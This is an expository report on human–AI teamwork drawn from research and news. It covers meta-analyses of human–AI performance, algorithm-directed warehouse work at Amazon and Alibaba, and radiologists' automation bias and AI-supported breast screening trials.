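*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

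The results depended on the task. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, the combination of person and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better on average (g = 0.19), but this gain was based on only 34 comparisons and was not significantly different from zero. The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered more than the task. The combination outperformed both when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of cases, the person received the AI's input and made the final decision, much as a checker does.

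Those experiments mostly predate generative AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. The same team has since produced a much larger synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find papers and extract their results, and included only experiments with generative AI. By October 26, 2026, it covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

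The second figure rests on just 171 comparisons, because most researchers do not test the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Even so, a new generation of systems and a new set of studies produced the same pattern. People gained most from using AI where it was better than they were, mainly in decision tasks. Combinations also did better when people and AI handled different parts of the job, although other features of those experiments may explain this correlation.

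The relevant comparison depends on what the employer would otherwise do. If the law requires a person to decide, the choice is whether that person uses AI, and on average people have done better with it than without it. If the employer could let the system run alone, adding a person has usually made the measured result worse.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments understate how well people could do. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study consisted of one session of about 30 trials, with no practice. Only ten papers included feedback on which answers were right. Human–AI combinations tended to beat whichever of the two did better alone when people had both feedback and an explanation of the AI's answer (g = 0.3), but did clearly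 worse when people had explanations without feedback (g = −0.31). None of the studies randomly varied feedback, so these differences may have other causes. Feedback may also help with one part of the job and hurt another. It could teach checkers when to trust the system, but in the experiments on rare targets, immediate feedback made people more inclined to say that nothing was there.

### When a second judgement adds accuracy

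If an AI system and a person answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 10% of the time independently of the other, they will both be right in 81% of cases, both be wrong in 1%, and disagree in the remaining 18%. How much the second opinion helps depends on how well someone settles those disagreements. If they toss a coin, they get half of them wrong, and the final error rate is 1% + 9%, or 10%, the same as with one opinion. If they choose correctly two-thirds of the time, the error rate is 7%. It falls to 1% only if they settle every disagreement correctly.

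A human check can prevent fewer errors if the person and the AI find the same questions hard. Suppose each is wrong 10% of the time, and half of each one's errors occur in cases the other also gets wrong. Both are then wrong in 5% of cases, so even perfect choices between their answers cannot lower the error rate below 5%. Independent errors make a larger improvement possible, but someone has to know when to defer to achieve it.

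In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss in their 2024 paper, people worked on two tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. When they classified images of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When they tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the people who most need the AI's help are also the least able to check its answers.

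However, expertise does not guarantee that people will use AI well. In a randomized trial reviewed by Sánchez, doctors worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

A person has a better reason to disagree with an AI when they have information it lacks. A radiologist who knows that a patient had an operation last year may recognise a shadow as a scar when the AI, which has only the image, reports a tumour. The radiologist can see why the AI went wrong without being better than it at reading images. A checker who has only the same image, and ten seconds to look at it, doesn't have this advantage.

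Adding checkers helps only if each is reasonably likely to spot the problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelled images in which targets were common or rare. Combining several people's judgements reduced most kinds of error, but not misses when only 10% of the images contained a target. In one of the studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets at that rate, so a majority vote could not help. If three people independently miss 20% of targets each, the majority misses about 10%, but if they miss 55% each, the majority misses 57%.

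Instead of giving the person the final say, a statistical formula can combine independent human and AI judgements. Berger and colleagues note that this reliably gives better results than either judgement alone. The formula gives each judgement a weight, so nobody has to decide case by case whom to believe. But the person has to answer before seeing the AI's answer, which takes more time than approving a draft.

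Another option is to give people only the cases the AI is likely to get wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used the AI's own confidence to select 122 questions for people to answer, of which the AI had got 76 (62%) wrong. Showing people the AI's suggestions raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a gain that could have been due to chance.

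Working through a problem with an AI may be more useful than receiving its answer. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who worked with an AI interactively scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher than they did alone, and improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing on the questions it got wrong.

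## What happens to warehouse workers who follow an algorithm's instructions?

In most of the experiments in the last section, people saw an AI's answer and decided whether to accept it. Warehouse workers rarely have that choice. At Amazon, they follow software instructions on which item to take and where to put it, and cameras and scales check that they did so.

### From the order to the box

Suppose a customer orders a book and a kettle. Allgor, Cezik and Chen (2023), in *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers*, explain how Amazon, their employer, gets such an order off the shelves. The two items join a backlog of items that workers have yet to pick. An algorithm selects enough orders from the backlog for the next few tens of minutes of work. The warehouse keeps copies of the book on many shelves, so the algorithm chooses which shelf to use and which worker's station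 to send it to. A robot then lifts the whole shelf unit and carries it there. After a minute, the algorithm runs again with the latest orders, and it may reassign any item that nobody has picked yet.

The algorithm's main purpose is to reduce how far the robots travel for each item. A redesign that began in 2015 cut that distance by 62%, and Amazon saved half a billion dollars because it needed fewer robots. The algorithm must also send each zone enough work to keep its pickers from standing idle, so another shelf should always be on its way to them.

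Projector lights at the station show the picker which part of the shelf to reach into, Supply Chain Dive reported in 2026 from a warehouse in Kent, Washington, that can handle a million items a day. The picker takes out the book and puts it in a container. Someone else may pick the kettle at another station several minutes later. Another worker brings the two items together, and a packer puts them in a box of the size the system recommends. *A visit to Amazon's robotic fulfillment center*, in Supply Chain Management Review, describes a machine that then weighs and measures the package and applies the address label if the figures are within the expected range. Otherwise the package goes to an inspection station, where someone opens it.

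### Which skills the software replaces

A picker who knew the layout of an older warehouse could plan a shorter walk. That knowledge doesn't help where goods have no fixed place and robots bring the shelves. The people who put stock away keep a little more discretion. In the Connecticut warehouse that Supply Chain Management Review visited, they used their experience to choose a space, though lights marked the shelves they should not use.

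Packing still takes some skill. Amazon says its systems specify the type of padding and the size of the box or envelope, but the packer has to make everything fit.

Workers can still spot damaged or wrong stock, but they rarely deal with it themselves. In Connecticut, they put anything that looked damaged or would not scan into a "hospital tote" for a special team. The manufacturing website AllAboutLean describes a stricter rule in Amazon warehouses where pickers walked the aisles. A picker who could not find an item in its assigned slot had to move on, even if they could see it in the next slot. The rule probably keeps the stock records accurate, since specialists can then find out what went wrong, but it gives the picker no practice in solving the problem. At the robotic stations, a camera photographs each shelf after picking, and software compares the photograph with what should be there.

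Amazon Robotics' chief technologist, Tye Brady, told Fortune (2019) that automation was moving people towards what they do best, namely problem-solving, common sense and thinking on their feet. That is a fair description of the specialists' job, but not of the picker's. Some of the other new jobs consist mostly of watching, the kind of work Bainbridge described. Truthdig's *Warehouse Diaries* is a first-hand account of working as a "jam breaker" near Pittsburgh, standing alone on a mezzanine while a robotic sorter directed thousands of packages.

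There is almost no direct evidence on whether warehouse workers have lost skill. None of the studies in this section tested how well pickers find goods without the software, or what share of wrong and damaged items they notice. Being able to find goods without the software may not matter much, because random storage leaves no layout to remember. A warehouse could easily test how well workers notice errors by planting mislabelled items and counting how many the workers report.

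### What Alibaba learned from packers who disobeyed

The best evidence on when warehouse workers depart from their instructions comes from packing. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm designed to minimize wasted space specified which items to pack, in what order and in which box. Packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, usually by switching to a larger box.

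Sun and colleagues identify two reasons why packers depart from the algorithm's instructions. Sometimes the packer had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. For example, a packer might see that a fragile item needed more room than its recorded dimensions suggested. Other times the instructions were so complicated that the packer could not or did not want to follow them exactly. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, mentions packages with many items or unusual shapes as examples.

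Packers were right in the first kind of case, at least by the standard of finding a better way to pack. The second kind is harder to judge. A packer who gives up on fitting the items into the recommended box and takes a bigger one wastes cardboard, but may be using the time sensibly. Because the 5.8% includes both kinds, it is neither the algorithm's error rate nor the share of its errors that packers caught. Overall, the departures made packing slower, presumably in part because packers tried the recommended box first.

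Sun and colleagues then redesigned the algorithm. The new version used machine learning to predict which packages packers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages. They tested it by randomly assigning orders to the old or new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller reports that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, because the time saved is worth more than the extra cardboard.

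The old algorithm assumed that packers would follow its instructions exactly. The new one accounts for what they actually do, which made the work faster without any new penalty for disobedience. However, it predicts what packers will do without assessing whether they are right, so it will give someone a larger box whether past packers chose one out of good judgment or impatience. The researchers wanted technology to support human discretion, yet each switch that the algorithm anticipates is a decision the packer no longer has to make. As with the translators whose corrections make good training data, the workers' departures from the machine's output helped to improve it.

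### When managers overrule the software

Amazon's warehouse managers have also been departing from an algorithm's instructions. The company is testing a tool that rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers who could move to busier areas, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), which cites documents seen by Business Insider. The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year, but Amazon calls the figures inaccurate.

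According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, the managers said they overrode such recommendations because the software failed to recognise urgency and could take people away from areas that needed them. One complained that it ignored individual employees' strengths and weaknesses. The managers may have known things that the software didn't account for. But they also have a reason to keep spare workers, since a well-staffed area is more likely to meet its targets. The internal documents described in IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026) record overstaffing at some warehouses and managers altering time records to hide hours.

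One of the documents lists enforcement as the final goal for 2026. According to another, Amazon cannot truly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. This is partly right, because nobody can observe the result of a recommendation that a manager ignored. But if Amazon enforced every recommendation, it could not find out when the managers would have done better. It could instead enforce them on randomly chosen shifts and compare the results, much as Alibaba compared its two algorithms.

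Amazon's spokesperson told Business Insider that managers still make the final staffing decisions and that the test covers only a small number of American warehouses. The company also said some of the quotations came from an early planning document and did not describe how the system works now.

Warehouse workers may object less to an algorithm's instructions than their managers do. UCLA Anderson Review reports on a field experiment in a Chinese warehouse in which workers thought tasks were assigned more fairly, and worked more productively, when an algorithm rather than a person seemed to be assigning them. Workers there cared most about equal treatment. A picker who suspects a supervisor of giving friends the easy jobs may prefer to have an algorithm assign the work.

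### Robots, pace and injuries

US warehouses have 5.5 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers, and e-commerce fulfilment centres have 5.9, compared with 2.7 across private industry, according to Labor Department figures in Occupational Health & Safety (2026). Robots could reduce the risk of injury by doing the lifting and walking, or increase it by making people repeat the same movements faster.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found that robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than traditional ones, but 77% more non-severe injuries. The data cover more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), severe injuries, such as broken bones and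 bad falls, kept people off work, while non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties but no missed work.

The effect of robots on total injuries therefore depends on the initial mix of severe and non-severe ones. If a traditional warehouse has 20 of each a year, the study's percentages imply that a similar robotic warehouse would have 12 severe and about 35 non-severe injuries, or 47 in total instead of 40. The total rises whenever non-severe injuries were at least about half as common as severe ones to begin with. A company that counted only injuries causing missed work would record a 40% drop.

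Pace seems to be part of the cause, because non-severe injuries rose most sharply in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays, although the robots are there all year. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People who worked with robots described the job as less exhausting, but some reported targets two to three times as high as in other warehouses. Some said they burned out or "zoned out". The study compares existing warehouses, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap. The data are also too old to cover Amazon's newer robots.

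Better job design might prevent some of these injuries. OnLabor, a blog about labour law, recommends that warehouse workers help design how people and robots work together, starting from the beginning of the design process. It quotes the MIT professor Thomas Kochan, who argues that employers should design technology and jobs together instead of choosing the technology first and considering its effects on workers later.

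Amazon has long argued that its technology makes work safer. Brady told Fortune that safety was the top priority and that the systems included ergonomic design from the beginning. In March 2024, the company reported that its warehouse injury rate had fallen in 2023, and partly credited new technology. Fanger (2024), in *Amazon Says Its Injury Rates Are Down*, reports that Irene Tung of the National Employment Law Project, a labour advocacy group, examined the same data and found that Amazon's workers still suffered a disproportionate share of the industry's injuries. Both can be true, because an injury rate can fall and still be high. The Senate HELP Committee, which covers health and labour, accuses Amazon in a report of manipulating its injury data to make its warehouses look safer than they are.

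### Drivers' scores and warehouse quotas

The apps and cameras that score Amazon's delivery drivers may well prevent crashes, as Sparrow and Henschke believe monitoring does in trucking. However, a braking score alone doesn't show whether a driver was careless or stopped for a child. Most of these drivers work for small contractors, which makes it less clear who is responsible for their working conditions. *What Trump Delivered for Amazon* (Eidelson, 2026) describes a record storm in 2023 that closed major roads in Southern California. Johnathon Ervin, who owned one of these contractors, thought it was obvious that the drivers should stay home. Federal officials were pursuing a landmark case about how far Amazon controls such drivers when President Trump put a former lawyer for the company in charge.

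Warehouse workers who fall behind can lose their jobs. CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* describes a system that tracks productivity and can issue termination notices to people who keep missing their targets. Amazon replied that software alone does not fire anyone and that managers can intervene. Leaked documents in PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* describe a similar system in Canada with constantly shifting targets.

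Several American states have passed laws on such targets. California's law, in force since 2022, requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing and bans quotas that leave no time for meal breaks, rest breaks or the toilet. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have followed with similar laws, but a federal bill lapsed in Congress at the end of 2024. That year, California fined Amazon about $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses proper notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed and said that it has no fixed quotas, a claim that the Senate committee called false in its report.

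These laws help a worker who misses a target because of a toilet break, and they make it harder to punish someone for missing a target they never knew about. They don't set a maximum pace, so an employer can comply with the notice rules and still have robots bring the shelves faster than a person can comfortably empty them.

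## Do radiologists catch the AI's mistakes?

Radiology offers better evidence than warehouse work on whether people notice the software's mistakes, because a biopsy or a later scan usually reveals whether a patient had the disease. Nobody has counted how many mistakes warehouse workers notice. Most of the radiology evidence comes from breast cancer screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists separately read each woman's mammograms (X-rays of the breast). If either sees something suspicious, they discuss it with colleagues and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Only about six in 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer.

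### Four ways to share the reading

The arrangement with the least role inversion uses AI for a second opinion. The radiologist reads the mammogram unaided and sees an alert only if the software's result differs from theirs. In a programme with two readers, the AI can instead replace one of them. The remaining radiologist may work without seeing the AI's findings or start from its marks on the image. In a third arrangement, used in the 12-hospital American study, the AI drafts the whole report and the radiologist edits and signs it.

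An AI can also clear the scans it classes as normal, so no radiologist looks at them. If it misses a cancer, no one finds the mistake until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

The early evidence was alarming. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. For each mammogram, the researchers chose a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

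| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists in the very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average. Dratsch was surprised that the AI's suggestions swayed even them, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

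These figures don't translate directly into missed cancers. Sánchez points out that the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice and did not involve a working product. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated wrongly without one. A wrong rating also doesn't always change what happens to the patient.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) compared each reader's performance with and without a real commercial AI system. Ten readers from Britain's national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then again with AI six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cases in which the AI had missed a cancer and another 14 in which it had raised a false alarm.

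For the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, or about ten of the 14 cancers compared with five or six. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer pauses on these images with AI, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47. The researchers, whom Hall (2026) quotes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, take this as a sign that people searched less hard when the AI had failed to highlight the right area. But the rate of pauses fell by only about 6%, while the share of cancers found fell by almost half, so much of the effect may have come from how the readers judged what they saw.

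The readers coped better with the AI's false alarms. In those 14 cases their specificity was 21% without AI and 39% with it, so they wrongly recalled fewer healthy women even though the AI had marked something. Low scores beside the marks may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious without AI. The AI marked three areas but scored none of them above 35 out of 100, and only two readers marked the image when they had its help.

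Lower sensitivity and higher specificity could also mean that the readers were more reluctant to recall anyone in the second session, which always included the AI. However, their gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, which suggests that the AI played some part.

An earlier eye-tracking experiment, Gommers and colleagues' *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found that radiologists using AI detected cancer more accurately, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The experiment included 12 radiologists and 150 women, half of whom had cancer, according to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*. The two results are compatible, because marks that draw a reader's eye will help when the cancer is under a mark and do harm when it is elsewhere.

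Reaching their own view first did little to protect radiologists from the AI's mistakes in an experiment in Milan, though it seemed to help the veterinary radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Filippo Pesapane and colleagues gave six radiologists 200 mammograms and secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed it in 36% of the altered cases. When they recorded their own reading first, they changed a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one in 34%. Both figures fell to about 17% when heatmaps showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI. However, the heatmap session came last, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same mammograms for a third time.

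Experience seems to protect people better against false alarms than against missed findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues asked nine radiologists to look for bulging arteries on 20 brain scans, checking the AI's marks before the original images. Where the AI raised a false alarm, beginners were certain that the artery was healthy 63% of the time without the AI and 23% of the time with it. The most experienced radiologists were certain 63% of the time either way. The beginners also gained the most from the AI, which raised their sensitivity from 69% to 100%. Many of the radiologists assumed that the manufacturer had designed the software to miss very little, and worried less about what it might have missed.

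### When radiologists trust the AI too little

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested AI as the first of two readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists, as second readers, read all the cases with the first reader's marks on the screen. The researchers chose at random whether the marks came from the AI or from one of five other radiologists, and whether to tell the second readers the source.

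Second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion if it came from the AI. When first opinions were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had read first. Second readers corrected a mistake in 19.1% of cases when they knew that the AI had gone first, compared with 13.6% when they did not know.

Final accuracy was nevertheless lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%). The researchers had set the AI to detect about as many cancers as the radiologists did, and at that setting it raised many more false alarms. Its specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers. The second readers removed many of the extra false alarms, but not enough to close the gap.

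The radiologists' suspicion of the AI also led them to dismiss cancers it had correctly marked. This happened in 13 readings, but they never dismissed a cancer that a human colleague had marked.

Across human and AI first readers combined, second readers corrected 213 of 446 errors, a catch rate of 48%, and turned 68 of 1,314 correct readings into errors, a wrongful override rate of 5%. Studies rarely measure both rates. At these rates, if all errors counted equally, second readers would introduce more errors than they corrected whenever the first reader was wrong in fewer than about 10% of cases. Among cancers, second readers found 20 of the 52 that the first reader had missed and dismissed 13 that the first reader had found.

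Radiologists also discounted AI findings in a working screening programme. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of nearly 55,000 women, an AI and two radiologists each read every mammogram independently, and any of the three could refer it for discussion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that radiologists recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone, but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Yet among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist alone.

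By these percentages, 1,000 flags from the AI alone led to 46 recalls and about ten cancer diagnoses, while 1,000 flags from a single radiologist led to 142 recalls and about five cancer diagnoses. The radiologists may well have dismissed other cancers that the AI had flagged. The researchers acknowledge that those mammograms may have contained signs a person could not easily see, in which case the radiologists had no way to tell a correct flag from a false one.

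*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023) suggests why radiologists often gain so little from AI. In its experiment, showing professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not reliably improve their diagnoses, but giving them more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also overlooked that the prediction and their reading were based on some of the same information, so agreement between them was weaker evidence than it seemed. The paper concludes that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

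Rajpurkar later argued for separate roles in an editorial with the physician-scientist Eric Topol. In a press release from RSNA (2025), he described the profession as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

In everyday practice, radiologists rarely disagree with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* describes an AI that looked for blood clots in the lungs of more than 30,000 patients at Northwell, an American health system. Radiologists who had seen its findings agreed with it in 98% of cases. In the other 2%, the AI was right 23% of the time, so the radiologists were right about three times out of four. The 98% is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the AI was nearly always right or that radiologists accepted its mistakes.

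### Results in screening programmes

Whether AI helps patients depends on its effect across all cases, including the great majority where it is right. Three large studies of breast screening have measured this effect, and in all three, screening with AI detected more cancers.

| Study | Women | Cancers found per 1,000 without AI | Cancers found per 1,000 with AI | Reduction in reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
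| MASAI, Sweden | 105,915 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 44.2% |
| PRAIM, Germany | 461,818 | 5.7 | 6.7 | Not measured |
| Córdoba, Spain | 31,301 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 63.6% |

MASAI provides the best evidence because the researchers randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, two read those scored 10, and every radiologist could see the AI's findings. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports no significant increase in false positives.

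Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. MASAI's final results, which epocrates summarises in *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), put these at 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it was enough to meet the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. (Some of the gain in sensitivity would disappear if one left out cancers that would never have caused harm.)

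PRAIM tested a workflow closer to a second opinion (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The software labelled more than half of the examinations as normal before anyone read them. It also picked out the 1.5% that looked most suspicious, but alerted the radiologist only after they had judged one of these to be clear. The alert showed them where to look again.

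Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. The women in the accepted cases turned out to have 204 cancers. The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only later follow-up can show whether they were right.

In PRAIM, which was not a randomised trial, the 119 radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI. Some used it for the scans it had labelled normal and went back to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis to correct for this. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI. More than half of the increase in detection came from DCIS, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, which in some women would never become dangerous.

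In Córdoba, the AI cleared low-risk examinations with no radiologist involved, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. For every 10,000 women, about ten more cancers were found and 70 more women were called back. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same.

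AI may be just as useful where only one radiologist reads each mammogram. In the Korean study AI-STREAM, detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women. In *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), the AI company DeepHealth reports that general radiologists' detection rate rose more, from 3.76 to 4.99, matching that of breast specialists. But the researchers had no data on interval cancers, and the radiologists knew about parts of the AI workflow, which may have affected how many women they recalled (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

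### Why experiments show bias and trials show benefit

Taib's experiment shows how much harm an AI can do when it misses a cancer, but the overall effect also depends on how often that happens. Suppose an AI lowers radiologists' sensitivity by 32 percentage points for the cancers it misses, as in Taib's experiment. If it misses 35% of all cancers, it must raise sensitivity by at least 17 points for the cancers it catches to do more good than harm, but if it misses 10%, a gain of about 4 points is enough.

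The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers (35%) in Taib's test set because the researchers chose the cases that way. PRAIM gives an idea of how often radiologists face such cases at work. Its software assessed every woman's mammograms, even when her radiologists did not use it. The radiologists who did not use it found 1,202 cancers, of which only 25 (about 2%) were in scans the software had classed as normal. This 2% is not strictly comparable with Taib's 35%, since PRAIM's software did not classify about 40% of scans, which is also one reason it seldom misled anyone. Even if seeing the "normal" label had made radiologists miss half of those 25 cancers, they would have found only about 1% fewer cancers overall, whereas the alerts accounted for 12% of the cancers in the AI group.

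PRAIM also contains a hint of automation bias. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labelled normal and 30 seconds on those without a label or an alert. Those using AI found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans that the software classed as normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. Those working without AI found 25 among 107,164 such scans, or 2.3 per 10,000. The numbers of cancers are small and the groups were not randomly assigned, so the difference may be a coincidence. Both groups referred about 5% of these scans for discussion, which suggests that the radiologists using AI were still willing to question the label.

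The mix of cases in the test sets also matters. Two-thirds of the cases in Taib's experiment were cancers, compared with roughly 1% in the real screening data that *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviews. Experiments therefore exaggerate how often an AI will mislead a radiologist. But radiologists who keep finding cancer are likely to stay alert, as Sossavi and colleagues acknowledge about their own experiment, so experiments may underestimate how readily a tired radiologist will accept a wrong all-clear after reading the scans of hundreds of healthy women.

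The third difference is the AI's threshold, the score above which it marks something as suspicious. A lower threshold misses fewer cancers but raises more false alarms. Because Taib's readers dismissed false alarms fairly well but followed the AI when it missed a cancer, the researchers recommend that manufacturers focus on reducing missed cancers. They also warn against marking too much, because readers spent 34 seconds on images with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none. The German software avoided part of this trade-off by using a cautious threshold for the normal label and a stricter one for alerts.

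A threshold that works in one place may not work in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers had to recalibrate Google's mammography AI when they ran it at 12 British sites. An update can also change the results. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the older version of a program gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. That was an improvement, but a radiologist who had learned what a given score meant would have had to relearn it. Hall quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good system may overlook such changes.

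American hospitals widely adopted an earlier generation of computer-aided detection for mammograms, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane partly blames how radiologists read alongside it. MASAI is much stronger evidence than the older systems had when hospitals bought them, but it doesn't show how radiologists will behave after ten years with an AI that is nearly always right.

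### Signing the AI's report

There is less evidence about AI-drafted reports. In November 2026, Aidoc released preliminary results for First Read, which drafts complete reports on CT scans and chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) gives the company's figures for more than 20,000 cases. Specialists who did not know which reports involved AI found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the figures were 3.3% and 4.8%.

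If independent studies confirm this, patients will be better off with AI-drafted reports than without them. But the figures describe finished reports, which can be accurate because the draft was good or because the radiologist corrected it. A radiologist who signed every draft unread would score well if the drafts were accurate enough. To measure how often radiologists catch the AI's mistakes, researchers would have to compare the drafts that contained errors with the reports the radiologists signed.

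American regulators have not yet cleared First Read for general use. In June 2026 they gave its chest X-ray function a "breakthrough" designation, as Imaging Technology News reported in *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). This designation speeds up a product's review but does not approve it.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

On September 2, 2026, Vara announced that it had received European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist and sends the rest to radiologists. Vara's chief executive says it is the first breast-screening AI with such clearance, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026).

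In PRAIM, which tested earlier versions of Vara's software, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans with the normal label. To find them, they recalled 1,905 women, or 95 for each cancer, while the alerts led to fewer than three recalls per cancer. Two readers spent an average of 39 seconds each on a scan, so finding each of the 20 cancers took nearly 170 hours of reading.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans the AI labelled normal, the detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than with standard double reading, rather than 17.6% higher, and there would have been 15% fewer recalls. A Norwegian study that Yao and Chae (2026) discuss in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* found a less favourable trade-off for three-dimensional mammograms. Sending only the AI's high-risk cases to a radiologist would have cut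 reading by about 70% but missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

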